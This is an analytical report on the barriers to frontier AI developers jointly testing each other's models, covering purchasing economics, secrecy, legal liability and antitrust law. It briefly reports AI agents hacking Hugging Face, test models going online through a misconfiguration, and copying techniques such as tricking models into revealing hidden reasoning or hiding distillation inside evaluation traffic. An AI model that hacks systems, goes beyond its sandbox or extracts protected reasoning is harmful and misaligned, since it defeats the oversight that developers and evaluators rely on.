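*Investigating cooperative purchasing performance* (2016) reports that many purchasing groups have conflicts over how to divide savings, time and costs. In *Unfair Allocation of Gains under the Equal Price Allocation Method*, Schotanus, Telgen and de Boer (2007) cite antitrust problems and the fear of free riders (members that benefit without contributing a fair share) as two reasons why groups fail or stall. They take both reasons from Hendrick's early study of purchasing consortiums, written for the Center for Advanced Purchasing Studies in 1997. They also cite Tella and Virolainen's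 2005 study of industrial consortiums for the complaint that joint buying makes purchasing more complicated.

These studies therefore don't support a single ranking of barriers. Non-members in manufacturing worried most about control and antitrust. Hospital buyers with experience of joint purchasing worried about control and coordination costs, but hardly at all about the law. People in established groups argued about effort and money. Loss of control is the only barrier that both non-members and experienced buyers rated highly, so it is probably the safest to generalise from.

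None of these surveys singled out organisations that had turned down a definite offer to join a group. Those organisations would be the closest match for OpenAI and Anthropic, which got as far as working on a contract with their lawyers. A company that has read the terms of a deal can say which clause it objected to, while one that has never had an offer can only guess what it would mind, and will tend to give general, respectable reasons such as antitrust.

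### Who gets the savings

Even a group that saves money for everyone can be a poor deal for its largest member. Suppose company A buys 90 units of a product at 5.50 each, and company B buys 10 units at 9.00 each. If they order together, the supplier charges both of them 5.40 a unit. Their combined bill falls from 585 to 540, a saving of 45, but only 9 of that goes to A.

A saves 0.10 on each of 90 units, or 9 in total. B saves 3.60 on each of 10 units, or 36 in total. B's bill falls by 40% and A's by less than 2%, although B could never have got this price without A's large order.

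A small cost of cooperating is then enough to stop the deal. If meetings, lawyers and paperwork cost each company 10, the two together still gain 25. But A loses 1 by taking part, so it stays out, and B goes back to paying 9.00. The deal fails because of how the companies divide the savings, since B has the same coordination costs and would gladly pay them. In a survey, though, A's purchasing manager would probably blame coordination costs.

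Purchasing groups commonly charge all members the same price per unit, which is easy to understand and sounds fair. Schotanus and colleagues prove that under this rule each member gets the savings on its own units but no reward for the discount its order brings to the others. Large members bring the biggest discounts to others, so they miss out on the most. In the researchers' main example, three organisations buy 60 items together at a shared price of 1,083 each.

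| Member | Items bought | Price per item alone | Member's saving in the group | Saving the group would lose without this member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 35 | 1,121 | 1,340 | 3,040 |
| Middle | 15 | 1,207 | 1,857 | 2,719 |
| Smallest | 10 | 1,262 | 1,795 | 2,385 |

The largest member adds the most to the group's saving and gets the least. Each figure in the last column is the saving of all three members minus what the other two could save without that member. All three together save 4,992, and the two smaller ones could save 1,952 as a pair, so the largest adds 3,040.

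How lopsided the result is depends on how quickly the price falls as orders grow. Schotanus and colleagues assume that the price per item is a fixed amount plus a second amount divided by the square root of the number of items. If a member buys q items out of a group total of T, its saving is then proportional to √q − q/√T. As q rises, the first term grows more and more slowly while the second grows at a constant rate, so the saving peaks when the member buys a quarter of the group's total. Above that share, the member gets less of the savings, even though its contribution to them keeps growing until its share reaches half.

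If a member increases its orders while the others keep theirs the same, its total saving starts to fall once its share of the group's orders passes 38%. The prices in the example of A and B happen to follow this kind of price curve very closely. A places 90% of the orders, so it is far past both thresholds.

Both thresholds depend on an assumed average discount, which the researchers chose as a compromise between two earlier estimates. With steeper discounts, the largest members do even worse. Groups that buy many products can avoid the problem, because a hospital that is the largest buyer of gloves may be a small buyer of drugs, and the two imbalances partly cancel out.

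In the model, every member of an equal-price group, however large, saves more than it would alone, and no smaller set of members could do better by breaking away. But the model leaves out the costs of cooperating, and those costs turned A's small gain into a loss.

A and B could fix their problem by paying different prices. If A paid 5.25 per unit and B paid 6.75, each would save 22.50, and both would still come out ahead after paying 10 for coordination. But B would have to accept paying 29% more than A for the same product, and they would have to agree on what each would have paid alone, which neither can easily check. *How to Solve an Allocation Problem?*, a case study of one purchasing cooperative, notes that groups rarely use the methods that are fair according to game theory, and that these methods tend to be more complicated than the unfair ones.

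B can also save money without forming a group. If A's supplier lets B order on A's contract at 5.50, B saves 35, compared with 36 in the group, and A saves nothing. Schotanus and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and it is the same as the piggy-backing that Dutch hospitals often use. It is attractive for small buyers, but large buyers may have no reason to allow it.

Evidence from real buyers only partly fits the theory. RAND found that small businesses were more likely than large ones to buy health insurance jointly, as the theory predicts. But in the survey by Huber and colleagues, larger companies were more likely to belong to a purchasing consortium. This may be because electronic consortia were new at the time and only large companies had the specialised purchasing staff to try them. The survey included few consortium members, which is another reason to treat its result with caution.

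### From gloves to AI evaluators

Volume discounts matter much less for AI evaluations than for gloves. A factory can make the ten-thousandth box of gloves more cheaply than the first. An evaluator such as METR depends on a few skilled people, who need several more weeks to examine a second developer's model. The evaluator can reuse some of its methods, but it probably has little reason to offer a bulk price. A joint contract would mostly save developers from negotiating access, confidentiality and publication terms separately.

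Those savings would be unequal too. OpenAI already has agreements with four evaluators, so it would gain little from a joint contract with them, while a developer with no such agreements would gain a lot. Like A, OpenAI could be put off by quite small demands on its money or time. The money would probably be trivial for a company that trains frontier models, but its lawyers and senior researchers have little time to spare in the weeks before a launch.

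Evaluations are also poorly suited to joint purchasing. The consortia that Huber and colleagues studied mostly bought standard goods and services, and left custom-made parts to each company. Testing a frontier model is closer to buying a custom-made part, because tests built for one company's models may not work properly on another's, as the 2025 exercise showed. Developers that hired an evaluator jointly would therefore have to agree on tests that suited all their models, or pay for much separate work on each.

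Losing control over purchasing matters much more to a developer than to a hospital. A hospital may end up with gloves its surgeons dislike, but a developer that gives up control over an evaluator's contract may lose its say over what the evaluator publishes and how long the work takes. A long evaluation can delay a launch. The developer's information is also more sensitive, because an evaluator learns where a model is weak, while a glove supplier learns how many gloves a hospital uses.

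Manufacturers mainly got around the antitrust problem by buying jointly with companies in other industries. For example, a carmaker can buy office supplies with a bank. Frontier developers can't do the same, because almost any company that needs someone to test its own frontier model for dangerous abilities competes with the others that do. In this respect, frontier developers are much more like the carmakers in Covisint than like Dutch hospitals.

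If developers do start hiring evaluators jointly, they will probably begin with something like piggy-backing, where one company negotiates good terms with an evaluator and lets others copy the contract. The companies would not have to negotiate together or share a budget, and each could keep its results private. The negotiating company would get nothing in return, but it would lose very little, and OpenAI has already done much of the work.

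## Fear of exposing secrets and creating evidence

When outsiders test a developer's model, they may learn secrets that could help a rival or put in writing a problem that later comes up in court. Both risks are greater when the tester is a competitor, because it can use the secrets itself and gains if the developer gets into trouble.

### What each level of access gives away

METR tests models for several developers, so it has to decide how closely to guard each thing they show it. In an account of its own security, METR (2026) sorts this information into four categories. Published results need the least protection, and unpublished work on public models needs a little more. The third category includes the outputs of unreleased models, models' hidden reasoning, and login keys to models without their usual safeguards. METR gives the most protection to architecture (the design of the neural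 network), training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

Most testers start with API access. If the model is already on sale, a rival that tests it learns little that it couldn't learn as a paying customer. Any customer can measure the model's strengths, look for jailbreaks and try to copy its skills. Testing an unreleased model also gives the rival weeks of warning about a competing product.

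Evaluators often need a version of the model without safeguards, so that they aren't just testing the filters. A rival with access to this version would learn how good the model is at things like hacking, and which of its abilities only the filters are holding back. Criminals would probably do more harm with it than a rival would, since they could use a stolen access key to hack with the unfiltered model. Accidents are possible too, and OpenAI has described incidents in outside tests of its models. In one, the British government's AI Security Institute had turned off the filters for hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access, to make the test more like a real attack. In another, the testing firm Irregular meant to cut its tests off from the internet, but a configuration mistake let the models go online.

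Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually hide this text, called the chain of thought, from customers. Safety testers want to read it because it may contain signs that a model is planning to deceive someone. Rivals would want it too, because text that shows how a model reached an answer is better training material than the answer alone.

A tester who sees the training data and methods could tell a rival how to build a similar model. That information can be more useful to the rival than a large collection of the model's outputs. A competent team could benefit from a single sentence about which kind of training exercise made the model much better at coding, and a tester can't forget that sentence on request. Training data can also be evidence in a lawsuit. Authors have sued several developers for training on pirated books, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed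 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of these cases.

Finally, anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model for the price of the computing power and train away its safeguards. Anthropic could cut off OpenAI's API access in 2025, but a developer can't cut off someone who has a copy of the weights. Testers seldom need a copy, though, because they can study a model's inner workings at the developer's offices, as Goodfire will do at OpenAI.

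### How a test can become a copy

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's skill with only API access, without seeing its weights or training data. The developer writes many problems, in programming for example, and sends them to the stronger model. The developer then throws away the answers that fail some check, such as code that doesn't run, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest.

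*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS on copying by Chinese developers, describes three other methods. A copier can trick the stronger model into revealing its chain of thought and train on that. It can use the stronger model to remove errors from the copier's training data. It can also have the stronger model grade the answers of the copier's own model, and reward the ones that score well. Grading is most valuable for work that is hard to check automatically, such as converting a large program to another programming language without breaking any of its features.

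A safety test can look much like this to the developer. The tester's software sends thousands of hard problems to the model and stores the answers, and the developer can't tell from the traffic how the tester will use them.

The amount of data matters, though. According to CNAS, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its R1 model to imitate good answers.

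The 2025 exercise was much smaller. Anthropic based each of its average scores on conversations totaling about 52,000 turns. Even at 1,000 tokens a turn, that is 52 million tokens, less than 1% of DeepSeek's set.

But some evaluators now use far more. In March 2026 a thief stole one of METR's keys to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use so many credits. If every token had cost $25 per million, the stolen credits would have covered 24 billion tokens, nearly four times DeepSeek's set. A rival testing a model could probably hide an attempt to copy it in that much traffic.

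A company can use fake accounts to copy a released model without a testing agreement. CNAS describes a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Cross-testing adds more risk when it gives rivals things they can't get through fake accounts, mainly unreleased models and hidden reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Musk's plan for cross-testing would give rivals access to a model a week or two before anyone else. Infobae reports that Musk also wanted Chinese companies to take part, so the testers could include companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude.

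It is unclear how much distillation helps. CNAS notes that measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and that nobody outside the companies has the materials to do so. Epoch AI found meaningful gains on specific benchmarks, but its measurements were limited. CNAS also argues that companies wouldn't run such elaborate campaigns if distillation didn't help, which is reasonable but indirect evidence. Even so, a developer's lawyers can advise against risking a loss without knowing its exact size.

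### Why test questions are secret too

The company whose model is being tested can also see the tester's private questions. If OpenAI runs a private test on Claude through Anthropic's API, every question passes through Anthropic's computers. Unless Anthropic has agreed not to keep the questions, they could end up in its training data, perhaps by accident, and make the test unreliable for Claude. OpenAI would then have to write new questions, which can take experts months in a field like biology.

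Some test questions are also dangerous in themselves. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to cover the steps that weapon-makers find difficult, and the marking scheme has to contain the right answers. Together, the questions and answers would be a fairly good guide to making a weapon, so an evaluator may have good reason not to share them with anyone, including the company whose model it is testing.

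*Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation, calls this the mutual privacy problem and argues that evaluations won't work well unless they protect both the model's owner and the evaluator. In cross-testing, each company is both owner and evaluator, so each has to worry about protecting both its model and its tests.

### What evaluators may see and publish

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits. METR also works for OpenAI, which is probably one reason Anthropic excluded architecture.

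Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require a few narrowly defined kinds of redaction, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company doesn't publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as facts about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

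Newer evaluators get worse terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like those in the top tier, may publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access.

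Under OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each evaluator gets only what its task requires. Apollo, for example, gets records of behaviour OpenAI flagged and how OpenAI intervened. ITPro reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will publish its findings.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic seems to have softened its position within days. OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

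According to the same report, the companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and forbidding evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A shared tester could comply with a ban on individuals by using separate teams, but a ban on whole organisations would prevent developers from sharing an embedded tester at all. The companies don't seem to have adopted the broader ban, since METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

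The redactions that evaluators have described so far seem modest. In a review of how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss, METR (2025) removed a reference to an earlier draft of an OpenAI paper, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential, but didn't change its conclusions. A developer can also influence a report without redacting anything. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

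### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation.

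The former employees called the company's reasons a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives their accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and that he had never shared its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

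OpenAI replied that all three had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that they agreed with the three about keeping advanced models easy to monitor.

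Neither side has said publicly exactly what information was shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month.

Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, its staff now have a reason to be more guarded with evaluators. Evaluators learn a lot from talking to the researchers who did the work, and OpenAI has promised them those conversations. A written list of what employees may discuss would help both sides, since researchers who have to guess will probably say too little. Researchers would have to be even more careful in cross-testing, where they would be talking to a competitor.

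### When a rival puts a warning in writing

Even if a developer keeps all its trade secrets, a tester's findings can still be used against it in court. In an American negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm. A rival's email describing the same harm is very good evidence that it could. Lawyers can often use such an email to prove to a jury that the company knew about a danger, even if they can't use it to prove that the danger was real. If the company knew and went ahead anyway, the jury may add punitive damages.

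A regulator could also compare the email with what the company told customers about safety and accuse the company of deceiving them. Shareholders could make the same accusation based on what the company told them, which is a serious worry for developers that may soon go public.

Developers already face this sort of scrutiny. California sued OpenAI shortly before the company announced its agreements with evaluators in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation, according to Tom's Guide.

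Musk thinks cross-testing would work because the threat of civil or criminal claims would deter companies from ignoring a rival's warning. Ehsan argues that the same threat makes a voluntary scheme unstable, because the first company to accept testing creates a record of its model's faults that it could have avoided by staying out.

I think both arguments are right, but about different decisions.

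Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that a rival will find a serious fault in its new model. Fixing the fault would delay the launch and cost $50 million. Releasing the model with the fault would carry a 20% chance of an accident. The accident would cost the developer $100 million if nobody had warned it, and $400 million if it had ignored a written warning.

Once the rival has sent a warning, the developer will fix the fault, because releasing the model anyway would cost $80 million on average (20% of $400 million), more than the $50 million cost of a delay. Without the extra liability, the developer would have ignored the warning, because releasing the model would have cost only $20 million on average. So Musk is right about what happens after a warning.

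But the developer first has to decide whether to let the rival in. If it does, it faces a 10% chance of a $50 million delay, or a loss of $5 million on average. If it refuses, there is a 10% chance of an unknown fault, which would have a 20% chance of causing a $100 million accident, or a loss of $2 million on average. Not finding out saves the developer $3 million on average, so Ehsan is right about this decision.

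The developer instead saves money by letting the rival test its model if each fault costs less than $20 million to fix. If courts treat a refusal to accept testing as negligence in itself, the developer is also better off with the test once an accident with an untested model costs more than $250 million. A law that required every developer to accept testing would remove the choice.

These numbers are invented, and real companies have other reasons to accept or refuse a test. For example, refusing a rival's test doesn't prevent a written record of faults, since the company's own safety team also records those it finds. Developers also accept neutral evaluators, whose reports are just as usable in court. OpenAI announced four agreements with evaluators soon after California sued it. Fear of creating evidence therefore can't fully explain why developers don't test each other's models.

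Unlike a neutral evaluator, a rival may gain if its warnings delay a competitor's launch, and sending a warning takes little effort. A developer could receive a dozen exaggerated warnings and have to answer each one carefully, in case a jury later reads the exchange.

### How medicine and aviation protect reports

Hospitals and airlines had a similar problem, and American law now protects some of their safety reports. Under the main law for medicine, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports and analyses of its mistakes to a patient safety organisation, which collects them from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain this material or use it in court. The law also forbids hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith.

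The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other original documents. An injured patient can still sue and use that record and witnesses to prove what happened, but can't use the hospital's confidential analysis of what went wrong. A criminal court can sometimes obtain the analysis after a judge reviews it in private.

Courts have disagreed about how far the privilege for voluntary safety reports extends. In 2014, Kentucky's Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't use it to withhold the kind of incident report that state rules already required. AI developers could face the same problem. New laws increasingly require them to report on safety, and a privilege for voluntary reports might not cover the same facts in a required report.

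Aviation's best-known reporting system began after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, and NASA took over handling the reports in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

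NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish pilots, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and the pilot meets a few other conditions.

This protects pilots from the regulator, but it doesn't give airlines general protection from lawsuits. Airlines also run their own voluntary reporting programmes, and courts have disagreed about whether crash victims' lawyers can see those reports. A federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege for the reports in 1997, in a case about a crash near Cali, Colombia. A federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise any such privilege in 2008, after a crash in Lexington.

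An AI developer would want protection from both plaintiffs and regulators. It could try to get some by having its lawyers direct the tests, because communications with lawyers are often privileged. But a company that shows a privileged document to a competitor usually loses the privilege.

Anonymity would also work less well in AI. There are thousands of hospitals and many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of frontier developers. If a report described an unreleased model that was unusually good at hacking, people in the industry could probably guess whose it was.

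A bigger problem with copying the medical law is that a full privilege would remove the extra liability that makes Musk's scheme work. In the example above, the developer would have no reason to keep the rival out, because a warning could no longer raise its damages, but it would then ignore any warning about a fault that cost $50 million to fix. Hospitals are also tempted to ignore warnings, but patients can still sue them using medical records, and licensing bodies can inspect them. A privilege for AI tests would need a similar check, such as ending the protection if the company releases the model without dealing with the warning. That would restore the pressure to fix faults, but it would also restore the developer's reason to refuse the test.

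### What the remedies leave exposed

Neutral testers solve much of the secrecy problem. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. No developer is known to have given a rival comparable access.

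METR works hard to keep its clients' secrets separate. METR (2026) describes its six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who evaluate it can see its outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions, because even saying that METR doesn't have access to a certain model reveals information.

These precautions limit one benefit of sharing a tester, which is that it can compare developers. METR, for example, tells its staff not to comment on companies based on non-public information. The more strictly an evaluator separates its teams, the harder it is for anyone there to notice that one developer has solved a problem another still has.

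A shared tester is also an attractive target for attackers. In May 2026, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally put some sensitive model data in a database that a software bug left open to outsiders. METR believes the attackers didn't find the bug, which an independent researcher reported. A shared tester's mistakes can also affect several developers. ITPro reports that misconfigurations at Irregular led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

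Secure computing environments could reduce how much anyone has to trust the tester. The developer puts its model into a sealed part of a computer, the tester adds its questions, and only the scores come out. Special hardware can let both sides verify which software is running inside. If this works, it hides the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer. *Position* explores this approach and cryptographic methods that hide the data mathematically. But computing on encrypted data is much slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious drawback with very large models.

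Both sides would still have to trust the maker of the hardware, and the scores would still reveal how good the model is. Testers who see only scores may also miss an automatic grader's mistakes, like those that OpenAI's researchers caught by hand in 2025. If the environment lets testers read conversations, they can also learn from what they read.

The easiest remedy is a promise not to keep data, like the one in the draft contract between OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a promise would make distillation a clear breach of contract, and it could protect the tester's questions as well as the developer's outputs. But it is hard to check that a company has deleted every copy, and its researchers will still remember the main findings. Deletion also makes a warning harder to defend. If a rival says a model helped plan an attack but has destroyed the transcript, the developer can deny the claim or say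 the tester misread the answer.

Two companies also can't promise each other that a court won't intervene. In 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. If someone sued over a model that a rival had tested, a court could likewise order the rival to keep any test records it still had.

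## How antitrust law treats joint testing

Antitrust law matters to shared testing because frontier developers compete with one another. If OpenAI and Anthropic agree on a test plan, an American court can examine whether the two rivals are using it to compete less, whereas a plan agreed between OpenAI and METR is an ordinary contract between a customer and a supplier. Courts would probably allow most joint testing. Agreements to hold back models, or to shut out a company whose model fails a test, are much riskier.

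### How a court decides

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a company that has promised its chips to one buyer can't sell them to another. Courts therefore apply the law only to unreasonable restraints.

A court first looks for an agreement. If a developer decides by itself to delay a risky model, section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply, even if rivals notice the delay and do the same. But an agreement doesn't have to be written. Courts can infer one when, for example, several companies each make the same unusual promise to a go-between, knowing that the others are making it too.

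If the companies did agree, the court asks what kind of agreement it was. A few kinds are illegal under the per se rule because they almost always hurt customers, mainly agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or restrict output. The plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made such an agreement. The companies can't defend it by showing that their prices were fair or their motives good. The Justice Department can also prosecute these agreements as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for individuals.

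Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by whether they promote or suppress competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition, such as higher prices or slower innovation. The companies can then show that the agreement also helps competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefits.

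Suppose Google and Anthropic agree to use the same hacking tests, and a smaller rival sues because the tests make its models look unsafe. Google and Anthropic would reply that the tests let customers compare models. The rival might answer that tests written by an independent body would have allowed the same comparison. Plaintiffs seldom win such cases, mostly because they can't prove harm in the first place.

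The law firm Holland & Knight calls the court's choice of legal rule "outcome-determinative" for agreements to slow AI development. State attorneys general, customers and competitors can sue over such agreements, as can the federal government. A private plaintiff who wins gets three times its losses. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a federal decision not to sue doesn't bind the states, so even a friendly administration can't fully protect developers.

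### Why safety alone is not a defence

The leading case suggests that a court would not be lenient toward an agreement between developers even if it prevented a disaster. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to give clients prices they could compare before choosing an engineer. The society argued unsuccessfully that engineers who competed on price would bid too low, then do inferior work that endangered the public.

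In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the trial court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding without deciding whether price competition was dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court didn't need to decide that. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only an agreement's effects on competition, and Congress had already assumed that competition improves safety and quality as well as price. The Court called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the law. An industry that wants an exemption has to ask Congress for one, as farmers' cooperatives and insurers had done.

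Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. This is a good argument against the idea that competition will produce enough safety, since customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. But the risks of a badly engineered bridge also fall mostly on people who didn't hire the engineer, and the Court still left it to Congress to make an exception.

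The ruling leaves some room for safety rules. In a footnote, the Court noted that judges had upheld sales restrictions that were a reasonable part of an effort to protect the public and didn't harm competition. It cited a case about a maker of hair products that restricted how its distributors resold them. But an agreement between a company and its distributors is easier to defend than one between rivals.

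So developers would have to defend joint testing by its benefits to competition. They could argue that it gives buyers comparable information, makes products better or saves money on duplicated work. Shared testing does have these benefits, but they do little to defend an agreement whose whole purpose is to slow everyone down.

### Standards that keep a rival out

Competitors can also misuse a safety test to exclude a product that threatens their sales. In *Radiant Burners Inc v Peoples* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of an Illinois company that made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The company had twice submitted the burner to the American Gas Association, which tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. The association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners, refused to give its seal both times.

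The company alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the tests weren't objective, and that the utilities had conspired to refuse gas to anyone who used it. Lower courts dismissed the case because they saw no harm to the general public, but the Supreme Court revived it. Nobody would buy a burner they couldn't get gas for, and the Court said that a conspiracy to withhold the gas was illegal by its nature, however small the victim. The Court ruled only on whether the company could sue, not on whether its allegations were true.

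Refusing the seal would have been much easier to defend if the utilities had remained free to supply gas. The Court later made it harder to condemn exclusions automatically. In a 1985 case about a cooperative of office-supply retailers that had expelled a member, it held that the per se rule generally shouldn't apply unless the group has market power or controls something that rivals need to compete.

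A testing body can also be liable when a member misuses its name. In the 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel if the water gets too low. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer for its version, which had a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive sat on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the boiler safety code. He helped write a letter asking the society about time delays, and the committee's chairman, who had helped plan the letter, wrote the reply. The reply suggested that a delay could be dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it against Hydrolevel.

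In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the society was liable for its volunteers' scheme, although it hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage the society to watch its volunteers more carefully. This was the first time a non-profit association had been liable for triple damages under the Sherman Act. The standards body that Hassabis proposed would face a similar danger, because AI companies would supply most of its staff. If an engineer on loan from Google interpreted a test in a way that hurt OpenAI, the body could be sued.

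The steel companies in the last of these cases lost despite their honest beliefs about safety. In 1980 a company that made plastic tubing for electrical wires asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve the tubing in the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments copy into law. The company said plastic was easier to bend and cheaper to install than steel. But there was some scientific basis for fearing that plastic would give off toxic fumes in a fire.

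An expert panel approved the plastic, and the association's members made the final decision by vote at their annual meeting. The steel industry recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, spending over $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel tubing, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when to vote, and the plastic lost by 394 votes to 390.

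A jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly because it believed plastic was unsafe. The jury still awarded the plastics company $3.8 million in damages, before the tripling that antitrust law requires. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the vote didn't have the protection from antitrust liability that lobbying a government has. Antitrust law lets competitors set standards together only on the understanding that the process will be impartial, and weak association rules don't make a biased vote lawful. The Court also noted that companies that agree to enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than those that only agree on one.

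Justice White argued in dissent that companies would now hesitate to speak against a dangerous product, since they might have to defend their motives to a jury. He also argued that the people with the most expertise usually work for companies with something to gain. This is even more true of frontier AI, where a testing body that excluded everyone with a financial interest would have trouble finding enough people who understood the newest models.

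### When carmakers cooperated on pollution

Companies that cooperate on something the public wants can also end up providing less of it. In 1955 the main American carmakers agreed to share their pollution-control patents royalty-free. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that the companies had used this cooperation to avoid competing to reduce pollution, including by agreeing that none would install new controls before the others.

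According to the government, the carmakers had also agreed in 1964 to tell California that they couldn't put exhaust controls on new cars before the 1967 model year. California then approved devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers fitted their own a year earlier than they had said they could.

The companies settled later in 1969 without a trial, a fine or any admission of wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement, called a consent decree, forbade them to conspire to delay pollution controls or to exchange confidential information about the controls, and made them license existing patents to others free of charge. The alleged scheme would have given each company little reason to invent a cleaner engine, because it would have had to share the invention with its rivals and couldn't have sold it before they did.

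The European Commission found similar behaviour half a century later. Many diesel cars inject a liquid called AdBlue into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A larger tank lets a car clean more exhaust between refills. From 2009 to 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed the technology at regular technical meetings. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and assured each other that none of their cars would clean exhaust much better than the law required.

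In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on companies restricting technical development. But the Commission found nothing wrong with some of their other cooperation on AdBlue, including a standard filler neck, common quality standards for the liquid and joint work on dosing software.

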